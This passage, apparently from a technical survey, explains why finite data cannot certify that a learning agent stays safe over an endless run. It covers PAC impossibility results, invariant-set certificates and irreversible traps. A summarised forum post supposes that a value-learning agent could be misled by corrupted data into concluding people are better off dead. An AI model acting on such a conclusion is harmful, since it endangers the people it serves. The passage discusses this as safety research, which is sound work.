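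Certifiers also want some assurance in case the program does have faults. Tests might cover 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights over their lifetime. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers first need confidence only in, say, six months of operation by a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in another six months with a larger fleet.

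Bishop and colleagues turn this into a method for introducing self-driving cars. They calculate a *confidence horizon*, the amount of further driving for which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. The horizon grows with each safe period but remains finite. A growing fleet uses up the permitted miles faster, so the horizon, measured in months, grows more slowly than it would for a fleet of constant size. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) still describes the method using a finite future horizon.

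Assumptions can limit confidence even in claims that don't concern an endless run. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting raises the conservative confidence in its reliability from 84.4% to about 89.9%, where it levels off. The limit depends on what the assessors assumed beforehand, not just on the amount of earlier evidence.

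Wu and colleagues proved that a robot exposed to random disturbances in a bounded region with fixed rules has a chance of staying safe forever only if the region contains a robust invariant set. The inspector's 10% belief in zero risk is therefore in effect a 10% belief that such a set exists and that the robot stays in it.

Such beliefs can be wrong, and even a small chance of error can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the probability is 10⁻² for the other 10%. A passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the second group. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini name the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments proved badly wrong.

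### A leak too small to notice

A learner faces the same difficulty when it chooses a policy. Suppose a robot must run forever in a space with two bays. It starts in the left bay and can move to the right bay at any time, but cannot come back. One bay has a sound floor, while the floor of the other gives way with probability p at each step, causing the robot to fall.

If p were zero, the robot could stay in either bay forever with probability one. If p is above zero, however small, a robot that stays in the bad bay is certain to fall eventually. The probability of never falling there thus jumps from 1 to 0, as in Tkachev and Abate's example. A very small p also makes the two floors hard to tell apart.

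Discounted measures have no such jump. With a discount factor of 0.99 and p = one in a million, the expected discounted cost of a fall is about 0.0001, close to the zero cost of a sound floor. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls a goal *robust* if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate estimate of the dynamics is also nearly the best for the true dynamics. Discounted reward is robust, but safety over an endless run is not. Suppose the learner estimates that the left floor is sound and the right one leaks, when the opposite is true. Its estimates are wrong by only p, but the policy that is best under them is certain to fail eventually.

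This is also why a designer can't always replace the safety goal with a discounted reward. Alur and colleagues show that, for some sets of states and actions, any discounted reward chosen without knowing the transition probabilities will favour the wrong policy for some values of those probabilities. The designer can use a long-run average reward instead. If the reward is 1 for every step before the first unsafe one and 0 from then on, the expected average is the chance of never failing. But this average has the same jump as the safety goal, so it is no easier to learn.

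The learner can find out which floor is bad only by seeing it collapse. If the bad floor collapses with probability p at each step, the chance of seeing no collapse in N steps on it is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of seeing a collapse, the learner needs about 3/p steps, which is 3,000 if p is one in a thousand and three billion if p is one in a billion. Since the learner doesn't know p, it can't tell when it has tested enough.

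### No PAC guarantee for safety

The usual guarantee in learning theory is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that, with a stated confidence, the result is within a stated error of the best possible. Alur and colleagues consider a learner that outputs its current policy after every sampled step. The learner is *PAC-MDP* if, with probability at least 1 − α, all but N of these policies have a chance of success within ε of the best achievable. N may depend on the number of states and actions, the goal, ε and α, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

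Their theorem states that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for the class of safety goals. The two-bay example is enough to prove it. Let L be the building where the left floor is sound and the right one leaks, and let R be the building where the reverse is true.

No policy is good in both buildings. Suppose that, for some ε below one half, a policy keeps the robot from ever falling in L with probability at least 1 − ε. Moving to the right bay in L leads to a certain fall, so under this policy the robot must stay in the left bay forever with probability at least 1 − ε. In R, the robot observes the same things until the left floor gives way, so it stays on the left and falls with probability at least 1 − ε. The best policy in R moves the robot right at once, and it never falls.

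Now suppose a PAC-MDP algorithm exists, and let N be its number of permitted bad policies for α = 0.1. Consider its first K = 2N + 1 policies, and make p so small that (1 − p)ᴷ is at least 0.9. If N is a million, p = one in 19 million is small enough. The contradiction then follows in four steps:

1. When the algorithm runs in L, there is a probability of at least 0.9 that at most N of the K policies are bad for L. There is also a probability of at least 0.9 that no floor gives way during the first K samples. Both are true with probability at least 0.8.
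2. A building with two sound floors produces any such sequence of samples with at least the same probability as L. When the algorithm runs there, most of the K policies are therefore good for L with probability at least 0.8.
3. By the same argument with R in place of L, most of the K policies in the sound building are good for R with probability at least 0.8.
4. Since no policy is good for both L and R, these two outcomes can't happen in the same run. Their probabilities can add up to at most 1, but 0.8 + 0.8 is 1.6.

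### The goals that are learnable

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) independently proved a result that covers many more goals. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for describing endless runs, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An LTL formula is *finitary* if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Safe for 100 steps" is finitary, while "always safe" and "eventually delivers a parcel" are not.

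Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary. The learner draws N samples and outputs a single policy, which must be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − α. N may grow at most polynomially in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/α. Alur and colleagues needed only one unlearnable safety goal for their theorem, whereas Yang and colleagues construct a counterexample for every formula that isn't finitary. Their impossibility result holds even if the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state.

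In a simple version of the construction, a robot stands at a junction with two switches. Pressing either one usually leaves the robot where it is. With probability p, the good switch takes it to a safe room and the bad switch drops it into a pit. Once in either place, the robot stays there forever. The environment has two versions, which differ only in which switch is good.

The goal is to reach the safe room eventually. With probability 1, the robot eventually leaves the junction, and the switch it presses just before leaving is good in one version and bad in the other. For any policy, the chances of success in the two versions therefore add up to 1. The best possible chance in each version is 1, so for ε below one half, no policy can be within ε of the best in both.

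A learner that has never seen the robot leave the junction can only guess. This happens with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in at least one of the two versions the guess is then wrong at least half the time. For the learner to fail with probability at most α, half of (1 − p)ᴺ must be at most α, which gives

N ≥ log(2α) / log(1 − p)

With α = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The requirement grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no single N is enough for every p.

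Yang and colleagues extend the proof to other formulas by looking for a pattern of behaviour that settles whether the formula is true or false if it repeats forever. A change after any number of repetitions could still reverse the result. For "always safe", the pattern is driving without an accident and the change is a fall. They prove that every non-finitary formula has such a pattern, and they build the junction around it.

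When the goal is a finitary formula, a designer can turn it into an ordinary reward problem. An extra part of the state records progress on the formula, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it satisfies the formula within H steps. Existing algorithms can learn such tasks with a known upper bound on the number of samples. The bound has terms proportional to H³ and H⁴, so making the window ten times as long can raise it by a factor of up to 10,000. The designer can therefore obtain a PAC guarantee for any chosen window without knowing the transition probabilities, but not for all windows at once.

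### Tests of fifteen algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, each pairing one of five ways of translating LTL goals into rewards with one of three standard learning methods. The tasks were the junction, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and a grid with traps and with squares where the robot often got stuck. For each setting, they repeated the training many times with different numbers of samples to estimate how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best chance of success.

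At the junction, the number of samples ranged from 10 to 100,000. For every value of p, this success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the number of samples grew. The number needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. Results on the grid were similar. A user who doesn't know p can't tell how many samples are enough.

Both tasks had an "eventually" goal rather than a safety goal, and the junction was designed for the proof. So the tests confirm that the difficulty affects real algorithms, but they don't measure how hard ordinary tasks are.

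### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems concern a learner that must succeed in every possible environment with no prior information about it. Learning can still be easy in a particular environment. If the bad floor gives way once in a hundred steps, about 300 test steps on it are enough to expose it with 95% probability. If the learner keeps testing both bays in a simulator, it will eventually see the bad floor give way, with probability one, and can choose correctly from then on. The theorems show that no number of tests fixed in advance is enough for every p.

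A small risk of collapse at each step is hard to detect, but it also takes a long time to do harm. If three million test steps on a floor pass without a collapse, the learner can be 95% confident that p, the chance of collapse at each step, is at most one in a million. A robot facing that risk has a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The same data don't guarantee any chance above zero of surviving an endless run, because they can't rule out a small positive p.

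The theorems also measure success against the best available policy. An agent that already knows one safe action, such as waiting at the depot, can stay safe forever without any data, though it may never do anything useful. However, both proofs allow the learner to fall during its tests and start again. An agent whose first fall is permanent has a harder problem, because it can't collect the most informative samples without failing.

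Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms for temporal-logic goals often work well in practice, even when the states are continuous. They suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. PAC guarantees exist under extra assumptions, such as when the learner knows the smallest positive transition probability.

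## What prior knowledge lets finite data certify an endless run?

Finite data can certify an endless run if the designer already knows something that rules out arbitrarily small hidden risks. This knowledge can be the list of possible transitions, a lower limit on their probabilities, an upper limit on how long the system takes to show its long-run behaviour, or the full range of the disturbances.

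### The graph of possible transitions

The *graph* of an MDP lists the transitions that can occur, without their probabilities. A designer who has the graph can run the elimination described earlier to find, without any data, every state from which the agent can be almost surely safe. In the building with two bays, the graph shows which floor can give way, however small the risk, so the robot can go to the other bay.

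The learner needs data when every route carries some risk. Suppose a robot can leave a platform by either of two ramps, and each ramp leads sometimes to a safe room and sometimes to a pit. The graph doesn't show which ramp is better. If the robot's motor starts only once in a million attempts, the learner needs millions of attempts to get a few useful observations. So besides the graph, the learner must know how long outcomes take to appear.

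Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, use a *mixing time* T, a number of steps within which the best policy's chance of success is within ε of its chance of ever succeeding. For a safety goal, success means reaching, without failing on the way, a region where the agent can stay safe forever. Their learner treats a state as unknown until it has tried every action there often enough, and it explores unknown states because it plans as if they were successes. With confidence 1 − δ, the final policy's chance of success within T steps is within 3ε of the best possible chance over an endless run.

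In a test with eight states, T = 15 and 95% confidence, the learner needed 55,321 steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 and 274,968 steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. It had already found the best policy after 204,468 steps but did not yet have enough data to confirm it.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) presents an algorithm whose formal input is T, but the proof assumes that the learned model and the true one have the same graph. The paper therefore counts the graph as required knowledge. Without it, a learner that has never seen a floor collapse could wrongly conclude that a collapse is impossible.

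### A smallest possible probability

A learner can recover the graph from data if it knows a number p_min such that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. If an action can lead out of a region, n attempts all miss the exit with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, set this equal to the tolerated error δ, which gives

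n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

Suppose the learner knows that an unsound floor collapses with probability at least p_min = 1/1,000 on each step. After 4,603 test steps without a collapse, it can be 99% confident that the floor is sound, and a sound floor never collapses. Without p_min, the same record would still allow a small risk of collapse on each step, which makes a fall certain over an endless run. If the learner has to check 1,000 state–action pairs with the same overall confidence, it can allow each pair an error probability of δ/1,000, where δ = 1%. This raises the number of tests per pair only to about 11,500.

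The result depends on p_min being correct. If the floor in fact gives way once in a million steps, it will pass the 4,603-step test with probability 99.5%, and a robot that stays on it will eventually fall. Ashok and colleagues consider knowing p_min a fairly light assumption in many realistic cases. For example, bounds on the reaction rates are typically known in chemical reaction systems.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the first such guarantee for MDPs without a time limit or discounting in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014). Their learning algorithm is given p_min and upper limits on the numbers of states and actions. It simulates runs and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the highest probability of reaching a target. If a simulated run stays in one region for long enough, the algorithm infers that the region is probably closed. They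 rewrote the work and corrected errors in it in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), where they describe the algorithm's main contribution as a proof that such a guarantee is possible.

The 2014 algorithm is far from practical. For a model of a consensus protocol with 272 states, Ashok and colleagues calculate that it would need about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update. Their own method estimates each transition probability separately and can use a handful of samples. In their example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. After five attempts, four of which end in the dead end, the method lowers the upper bound on the probability of reaching the target from 1 to 0.68. The method also covers games in which one player tries to avoid the target, so it can handle an agent that tries to avoid an unsafe set.

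Tests of the method covered 16 problems, with 30 minutes for each. When the learner was given only p_min, the gap between its bounds fell below 0.1 on six problems and did not shrink on five. When it was also given the number of possible next states for each action, the gap fell below 0.1 on all 16 and below 0.01 on 15. If the learner is told that an action has three possible outcomes, it can rule out any others once it has observed all three.

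### The time long-run behaviour takes to appear

Perez and colleagues replace both assumptions with one number, the *ε-recurrence time*. Once a run enters a *closed class*, it stays there and keeps returning to every state in the class. The ε-recurrence time of a policy is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some closed class at least twice. The ε-recurrence time of an MDP is the largest ε-recurrence time of any policy that depends only on the present state.

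If a robot stays on a floor that gives way with probability p per step, the closed class is the bottom of the hole. With ε = 0.05, T is about 3/p, which is also the number of steps a learner needs to see a collapse. The impossibility theorems don't apply because the permitted number of samples now grows with T. A learner that knows T therefore knows how many steps it must observe before the absence of a collapse is evidence of safety.

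Their algorithm explores in much the same way as Fu and Topcu's and returns a policy within 6ε of the best with confidence 1 − δ. For N states and A actions, it needs

k ≥ (NT/ε)² × ln(2NA/δ) / 2

samples of each state–action pair. One of the test tasks is a small grid with a trap, where N = 12, A = 4 and T = 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, k is about 71 million, and the guarantee is only that the policy's chance of success is within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes and produced the best policy in every run that the researchers observed, so they suspect that k is larger than necessary.

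A designer who knows only p_min can calculate an upper limit on T from it, but the limit may be far too high. For this grid, with 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, the paper's formula gives about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19.

All these methods let the learner restart after a failure. They certify the final policy but don't keep the learner safe while it learns.

### A known range of disturbances

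Wu and colleagues certify endless safety for systems with continuous states. In their model, the next state is f(x, d), and the designer knows f and the full range of the disturbance d but not how likely each value is. By their equivalence theorem, a system can have a nonzero chance of staying safe forever only if it has a robust invariant set, so their procedure starts by looking for one.

1. *Compute the invariant set.* The designer looks for a function v that is negative outside the safe region and satisfies v(f(x, d)) ≥ c·v(x) for every safe x and every possible d, with c between 0 and 1. If v is at least zero now, it is at least zero at the next step, so the states where v ≥ 0 form a robust invariant set. This step uses no samples.
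2. *Certify the way there.* The designer looks for a second function h that is at most zero outside the safe region. At every safe state outside the invariant set, h must grow by at least a factor g > 1 under each of M sampled disturbances.
3. *Count the steps.* If h starts at β or more and cannot exceed h_max outside the invariant set, it can keep growing for only a limited time. The system must enter the invariant set within K steps, where K is the whole part of log(h_max/β)/log g, plus one. With growth of 10% per step and a start at 40% of the maximum, K is 10.

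The samples cover only some of the possible disturbances, so a new one may break the growth condition. The designer also chooses the coefficients of h after seeing the samples, so h may fit them better than it fits new disturbances. A result from *scenario optimisation*, which replaces infinitely many conditions with a random sample of them, limits this error. If h is a weighted sum of m fixed functions and

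M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

then with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance satisfies the condition with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever state the system is in. The disturbances are independent, so the condition holds for K steps in a row with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. After that the system is in the invariant set and stays there, so

P( safe forever ) ≥ (1 − ε)ᴷ

Suppose ε = 0.001, δ is one in a million, m = 20 and K = 10. The formula requires about 67,600 samples, and the system is then safe forever with probability at least 0.999¹⁰, or 99%. A finite-window guarantee with the same risk per step would fall to 37% after a thousand steps. The 99% guarantee doesn't weaken as the run goes on, because its exponent counts only the steps on the way to the invariant set.

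### Results on nine test systems

Wu and colleagues tested the procedure on nine systems with two to six state variables. They used δ = 0.001, ε = 0.03 and between 1,194 and 2,394 samples. Average computation times ranged from 23 seconds to 16 minutes. The table gives the share of the safe region they could certify for five of the systems.

| System | Invariant set (always safe) | At least 80% safe forever | At least 50% safe forever |
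|---|---|---|---|
| Disc with shrinking distance | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Predator and prey | 67% | 89% | 92% |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 30% | 57% | 64% |
| Jet engine | 65% | 89% | 90% |
| Six-variable system | 6.5% | 19% | 73% |

The first row shows the disc example from earlier, where the largest robust invariant set is the inner tenth of the area. A method that requires h to grow under every possible disturbance certifies nothing beyond that tenth. The sampled method certifies a 94% chance of endless safety from a point at distance 0.45. With the same ε, an earlier method for finite windows guarantees almost nothing for that point beyond 100 steps.

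The bounds are conservative. In the predator–prey system, the guarantee was 97%, but simulated disturbances satisfied the growth condition more than 99.6% of the time. On the disc, the true chance of survival is close to 1 almost everywhere, so the low certified figures mostly reflect the small number of samples and the method's conservatism. More samples strengthen the per-step guarantee, but each one adds a condition that h must meet. The largest certifiable region on the disc therefore shrank as ε fell from 0.15 to 0.03 and the number of samples rose from 306 to 1,528.

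### Confidence in the data and the chance of failure

In these formulas δ is the chance that unrepresentative samples lead the designer to accept a bad certificate, and no longer the tolerated chance of failure. Whether the designer accepts a bad certificate is settled once, before the system starts. The chance of failure, at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴷ, comes from the disturbances during the run.

The difference matters when a fleet of robots relies on one certificate. In the worked example, about ten robots in a thousand may fail even if the certificate is good. The chance that it is bad is at most one in a million, but the bound may then be wrong for all thousand robots at once. Robots that start inside the invariant set are safe either way, because that set doesn't depend on the samples.

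Raising confidence takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the failure rate. Lowering δ from one in a million to one in a billion raises the number of samples from about 67,600 to 81,400, while lowering ε by the same factor of a thousand would raise it to about 68 million.

### If the range is wider than assumed

The word "unknown" in the paper's title refers only to the distribution of the disturbances. The guarantee can fail if the designer is wrong about f or about the range of d.

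The designer of the earlier car, whose steering can correct 30 centimetres per step, might believe that no gust moves it further than that, when in fact one gust in a million would throw it out of the lane from any position. The car's chance of staying in its lane forever is then zero instead of one, and it has about an even chance of leaving the lane within 693,000 gusts. A sample of 67,600 gusts has a 93% chance of containing no such gust, so the data will probably not reveal the mistake.

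A designer can allow for this by assuming a wider range than seems likely. If the true range is narrower, the certificate is still valid. But the invariant set shrinks as the assumed range grows. On the disc, if d can lie anywhere between −D and D, the inner disc is invariant only where

r² ≤ 0.5/D − 0.4

This covers 10% of the area at D = 1, about 5.5% at D = 1.1, and only the centre point at D = 1.25. If the designer assumes D = 1 but the true value is 1.1, eight disturbances of 1.1 in a row take the system from the edge of the supposedly invariant disc out of the safe region.

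### Confidence that lasts as long as the run

The guarantees so far come from a single analysis of the data. An agent that never stops learning analyses its data repeatedly, and each analysis is another chance for error.

Suppose a learner estimates how often its wheels slip. For any single t chosen in advance, *Hoeffding's inequality* guarantees that the estimate after t samples is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2t)) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. If the learner applies this bound at every t, the error will eventually exceed it, because by the *law of the iterated logarithm*, random errors occasionally exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√t, however large t is. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) uses this law to show that a closely related fixed-time bound cannot hold at all times.

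One remedy is to divide the error budget δ among all the steps, giving step t the share

δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to δ. By Boole's inequality, all the intervals are then correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Each interval is wider as a result, because ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2/δₜ), which grows with t.

The learner can save some of this width by updating its interval only when the number of samples has doubled, because an interval that was correct earlier remains correct. It then has to divide the budget among far fewer updates. For δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives these margins of error, in percentage points:

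| Samples | One time fixed in advance | Every step | Every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4.2 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| About a million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| About a billion | 0.0041 | 0.0146 | 0.0072 |

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that updating at powers of two achieves the best possible rate, with a width proportional to √(log log t / t) for large t. Better methods can improve the constants, but only up to a point. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that any bound that is tighter later must be looser early on, because a single error probability must cover all times.

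These intervals protect the learner from misleading data, but they can't show that an unseen outcome is impossible. If the learner knows p_min, it can rule the outcome out for good once the upper limit on the outcome's probability falls below p_min.

The same division of the budget lets an agent repeat Wu and colleagues' procedure with new samples any number of times. In the worked example, the thousandth certificate needs about 96,300 samples instead of 67,600, and the millionth needs about 123,900. The probability that all the certificates are valid is then at least 0.999999.

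The risk of failure is much harder to divide. If the agent repeatedly leaves the invariant set and needs a new certificate to return, each trip may add a 1% chance of failure, and the guaranteed probability of safety falls to zero over infinitely many trips. To keep the total risk below a fixed limit, the agent could also reduce ε in proportion to 1/t². But the number of samples is proportional to 1/ε, so the thousandth certificate would need about 158 billion samples. An agent that stays in the invariant set after its first trip takes no further risk and needs no more certificates.

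## Can an agent find out which actions are fatal without taking them?

An agent can identify fatal actions without taking them only if it can learn about them from what it already knows or can safely observe. The learners described so far mostly gathered their data in a simulator or started again after a fall. An agent with a single endless run can't start again, and an untried action may be fatal the first time.

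### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to a room where it earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a room where it earns nothing. The robot can never come back through either door, and it has no way to tell them apart beforehand. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

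Learning theory measures failure by *regret*, the reward that a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earns. The usual goal is *sublinear* regret, meaning that the average regret per step shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the two doors to show that this goal can be impossible. If the robot goes left with probability q, its expected regret after m steps is qm in a building where the left door is bad and (1 − q)m in a building where the right door is bad. These add up to m, so in at least one building the robot's expected regret averages at least half a unit per step, however long it runs.

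Safety cannot be guaranteed either, as in the example of the junction with two switches. If the bad room counts as unsafe, no policy can guarantee better than an even chance of avoiding it in both buildings.

The robot may have a third option, such as waiting outside for a reward of 0.4 per step. If it always waits, it stays safe forever but earns 0.6 less per step than the best policy. So the door example rules out a guarantee of both safety and nearly the best reward, but not a guarantee of safety alone.

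### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

Most learning guarantees assume the agent can recover from any error. Some assume that somebody regularly resets the agent to its starting state. Others assume a *communicating* MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so an agent that picks a bad door loses only the time it takes to come back. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) cites a classic lower bound on regret, proportional to √(DSAT) for S states, A actions and T steps. D is the *diameter*, the expected time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that time is longest. A single trap makes the diameter infinite. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses a three-state version of the two doors to show that learning can be impossible, and then adopts a weaker form of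 the communicating assumption.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* replaces these assumptions with *recoverability*. Imagine one agent that behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then optimally, and another that behaves optimally from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their prospects after step t shrinks to zero as t grows. Whether it does depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that needs an hour to recover loses little if it plans for the next century. An agent with a fixed discount factor never looks further ahead than it did at first, so recovery has to become faster over time, and even a communicating environment may not be recoverable.

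Another approach changes the comparison instead of the environment, measuring the agent against the best policy *from the states the agent actually reaches*. A robot in the bad room earns nothing, but neither would any other policy there, so its regret from then on is zero. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* points out that this definition allows sublinear regret without any assumption about the structure of the environment. Such a regret bound gives no guarantee of safety, because an agent that destroys itself at the first step can satisfy it.

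### Why curiosity is fatal

*Asymptotic optimality* is a goal of this kind. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions, both based on the *value* of a policy, which is a weighted average of its future rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones get less weight. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between the best possible value from its present situation and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal under both definitions.

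They proved that, for any computable discount function, no agent is strongly optimal in all deterministic *computable* environments, those whose behaviour a computer program can calculate. Their proof covers only deterministic policies, whose value must drop when they begin a long exploration. But a random policy can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring shrinks towards zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents such an agent, called Inq, which is strongly optimal in all computable environments as long as it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

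Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that if an agent meets this standard, then with probability one any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a way to earn nearly maximal rewards forever.

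The proof shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose an agent keeps passing a lever but pulls it only a hundred times in its entire run. Imagine a second environment that matches the true one until the 101st pull and gives the maximum reward forever after it. If the true environment is computable, so is this one. The agent never makes that pull, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, one more pull would always give a value of 1, but the agent's own value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero, so it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

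The same argument applies to any number of pulls and to any fixed sequence of actions in any recurring situation, so the agent must try every such sequence infinitely often. If each attempt at one of these sequences destroys the agent with at least some fixed positive probability, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually. Making the attempts increasingly rare only delays this, as with the robot that crosses the landing on deliveries 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

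An event is *inaccessible* once no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could cause it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They concede that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that loses every means of self-destruction must also have lost most other abilities. The word fits less well when the event is narrower. A locked gate in front of a stairwell makes falling down it inaccessible to a robot without making the robot less capable in other ways.

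The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since it covers only situations that make up a positive fraction of all steps. Asymptotic optimality requires much less than sublinear regret does. The agent only has to do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up, but even this requirement is enough to doom it.

The theorem depends on the size of the class of environments. The agent has to keep pulling the lever because it can't exclude an environment where the 101st pull leads to heaven. An agent whose designer has ruled out such environments can stop. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing a great opportunity.

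An ordinary Bayesian agent also stops exploring at some point. In an example from the same paper, one action always yields a reward of 0.5. Another yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to it yielding 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will always yield 0. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.456, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent never tries again and won't find out if the action starts yielding 1 at step 500.

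Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world, and they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. But an agent that may stop exploring depends heavily on its prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs "dogmatic" priors, under which the agent believes that any departure from a given policy leads to hell. One such agent predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, although random guessing would get half right.

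### Safe in the limit

A guarantee about the limit does not constrain any finite number of steps. An agent that causes a disaster at step 5 and never does harm again is safe in the limit. An agent whose risk at step t is 0.01/t is also safe in the limit, because its risk tends to zero, but it is certain to fail eventually.

The forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that an agent that learns from observation what people want isn't safe for its whole life with probability one. Some finite series of observations would presumably convince such an agent that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, so they could, with some probability, write exactly this series. The post also argues that the agent is probably still safe in the limit, because the long-run share of flipped bits is small enough for a competent learner to cope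 with.

This argument rules out δ = 0 but no positive δ. Commenters noticed that the post's wording could also mean that the agent is certain to become unsafe, and its author replied that he meant only that the probability is above zero. One commenter added that an agent with more data would need more false data to change its beliefs. If the same short series of errors were always enough to do this, the risk would never fall below some fixed level, and failure would be certain over an endless run. If the number of errors required grows in proportion to the agent's experience, the risk can fall exponentially, and the chance of never failing stays above zero.

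Another commenter objected to the post's title. He thought the post showed only that nobody had yet proved anything stronger than safety in the limit, and he suggested looking for a PAC-type bound. Others discussed an agent that hands over to an advisor when it is unsure, with guarantees that cover more than the limit.

They also disagreed about how common traps are. One participant proposed assuming that a baseline policy can always return to the best course within a limited time. When told that this is usually impossible in the real world, he answered that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences. If he is right, recoverability holds approximately, but the approximation leaves out the rare actions that matter for safety.

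### Going only where there is a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) lets an agent explore only while it can probably get home. The agent doesn't know the dynamics but has a probability distribution over them. Its exploration policy is safe at level 0.9 if there is a return policy that takes it home with probability at least 0.9 from wherever it is when recalled at a random moment.

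The definition requires a single return policy that works for most of the dynamics the agent considers possible, so knowing that some way back exists isn't enough. Suppose the agent can enter a room with two exits and knows that one of them leads home, but not which one. Inside the room, it would face Heaven or Hell.

The agent also can't replace its uncertain beliefs with their average. Suppose a path back is either open or permanently blocked, with equal probability. In the averaged model each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get home, but in reality a blocked path stays blocked and retrying doesn't help.

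Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easy to check. In one of their grid worlds, the agent can always step down but can climb only one level at a time. Moving east has a 0.2 chance of stranding it. The stricter condition doubles this risk estimate to 0.4, so the agent moves east only if the required probability of safety is 0.6 or lower.

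They also simulated 15,000 steps of a rover on two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. At a level of 100%, safe exploration was impossible.

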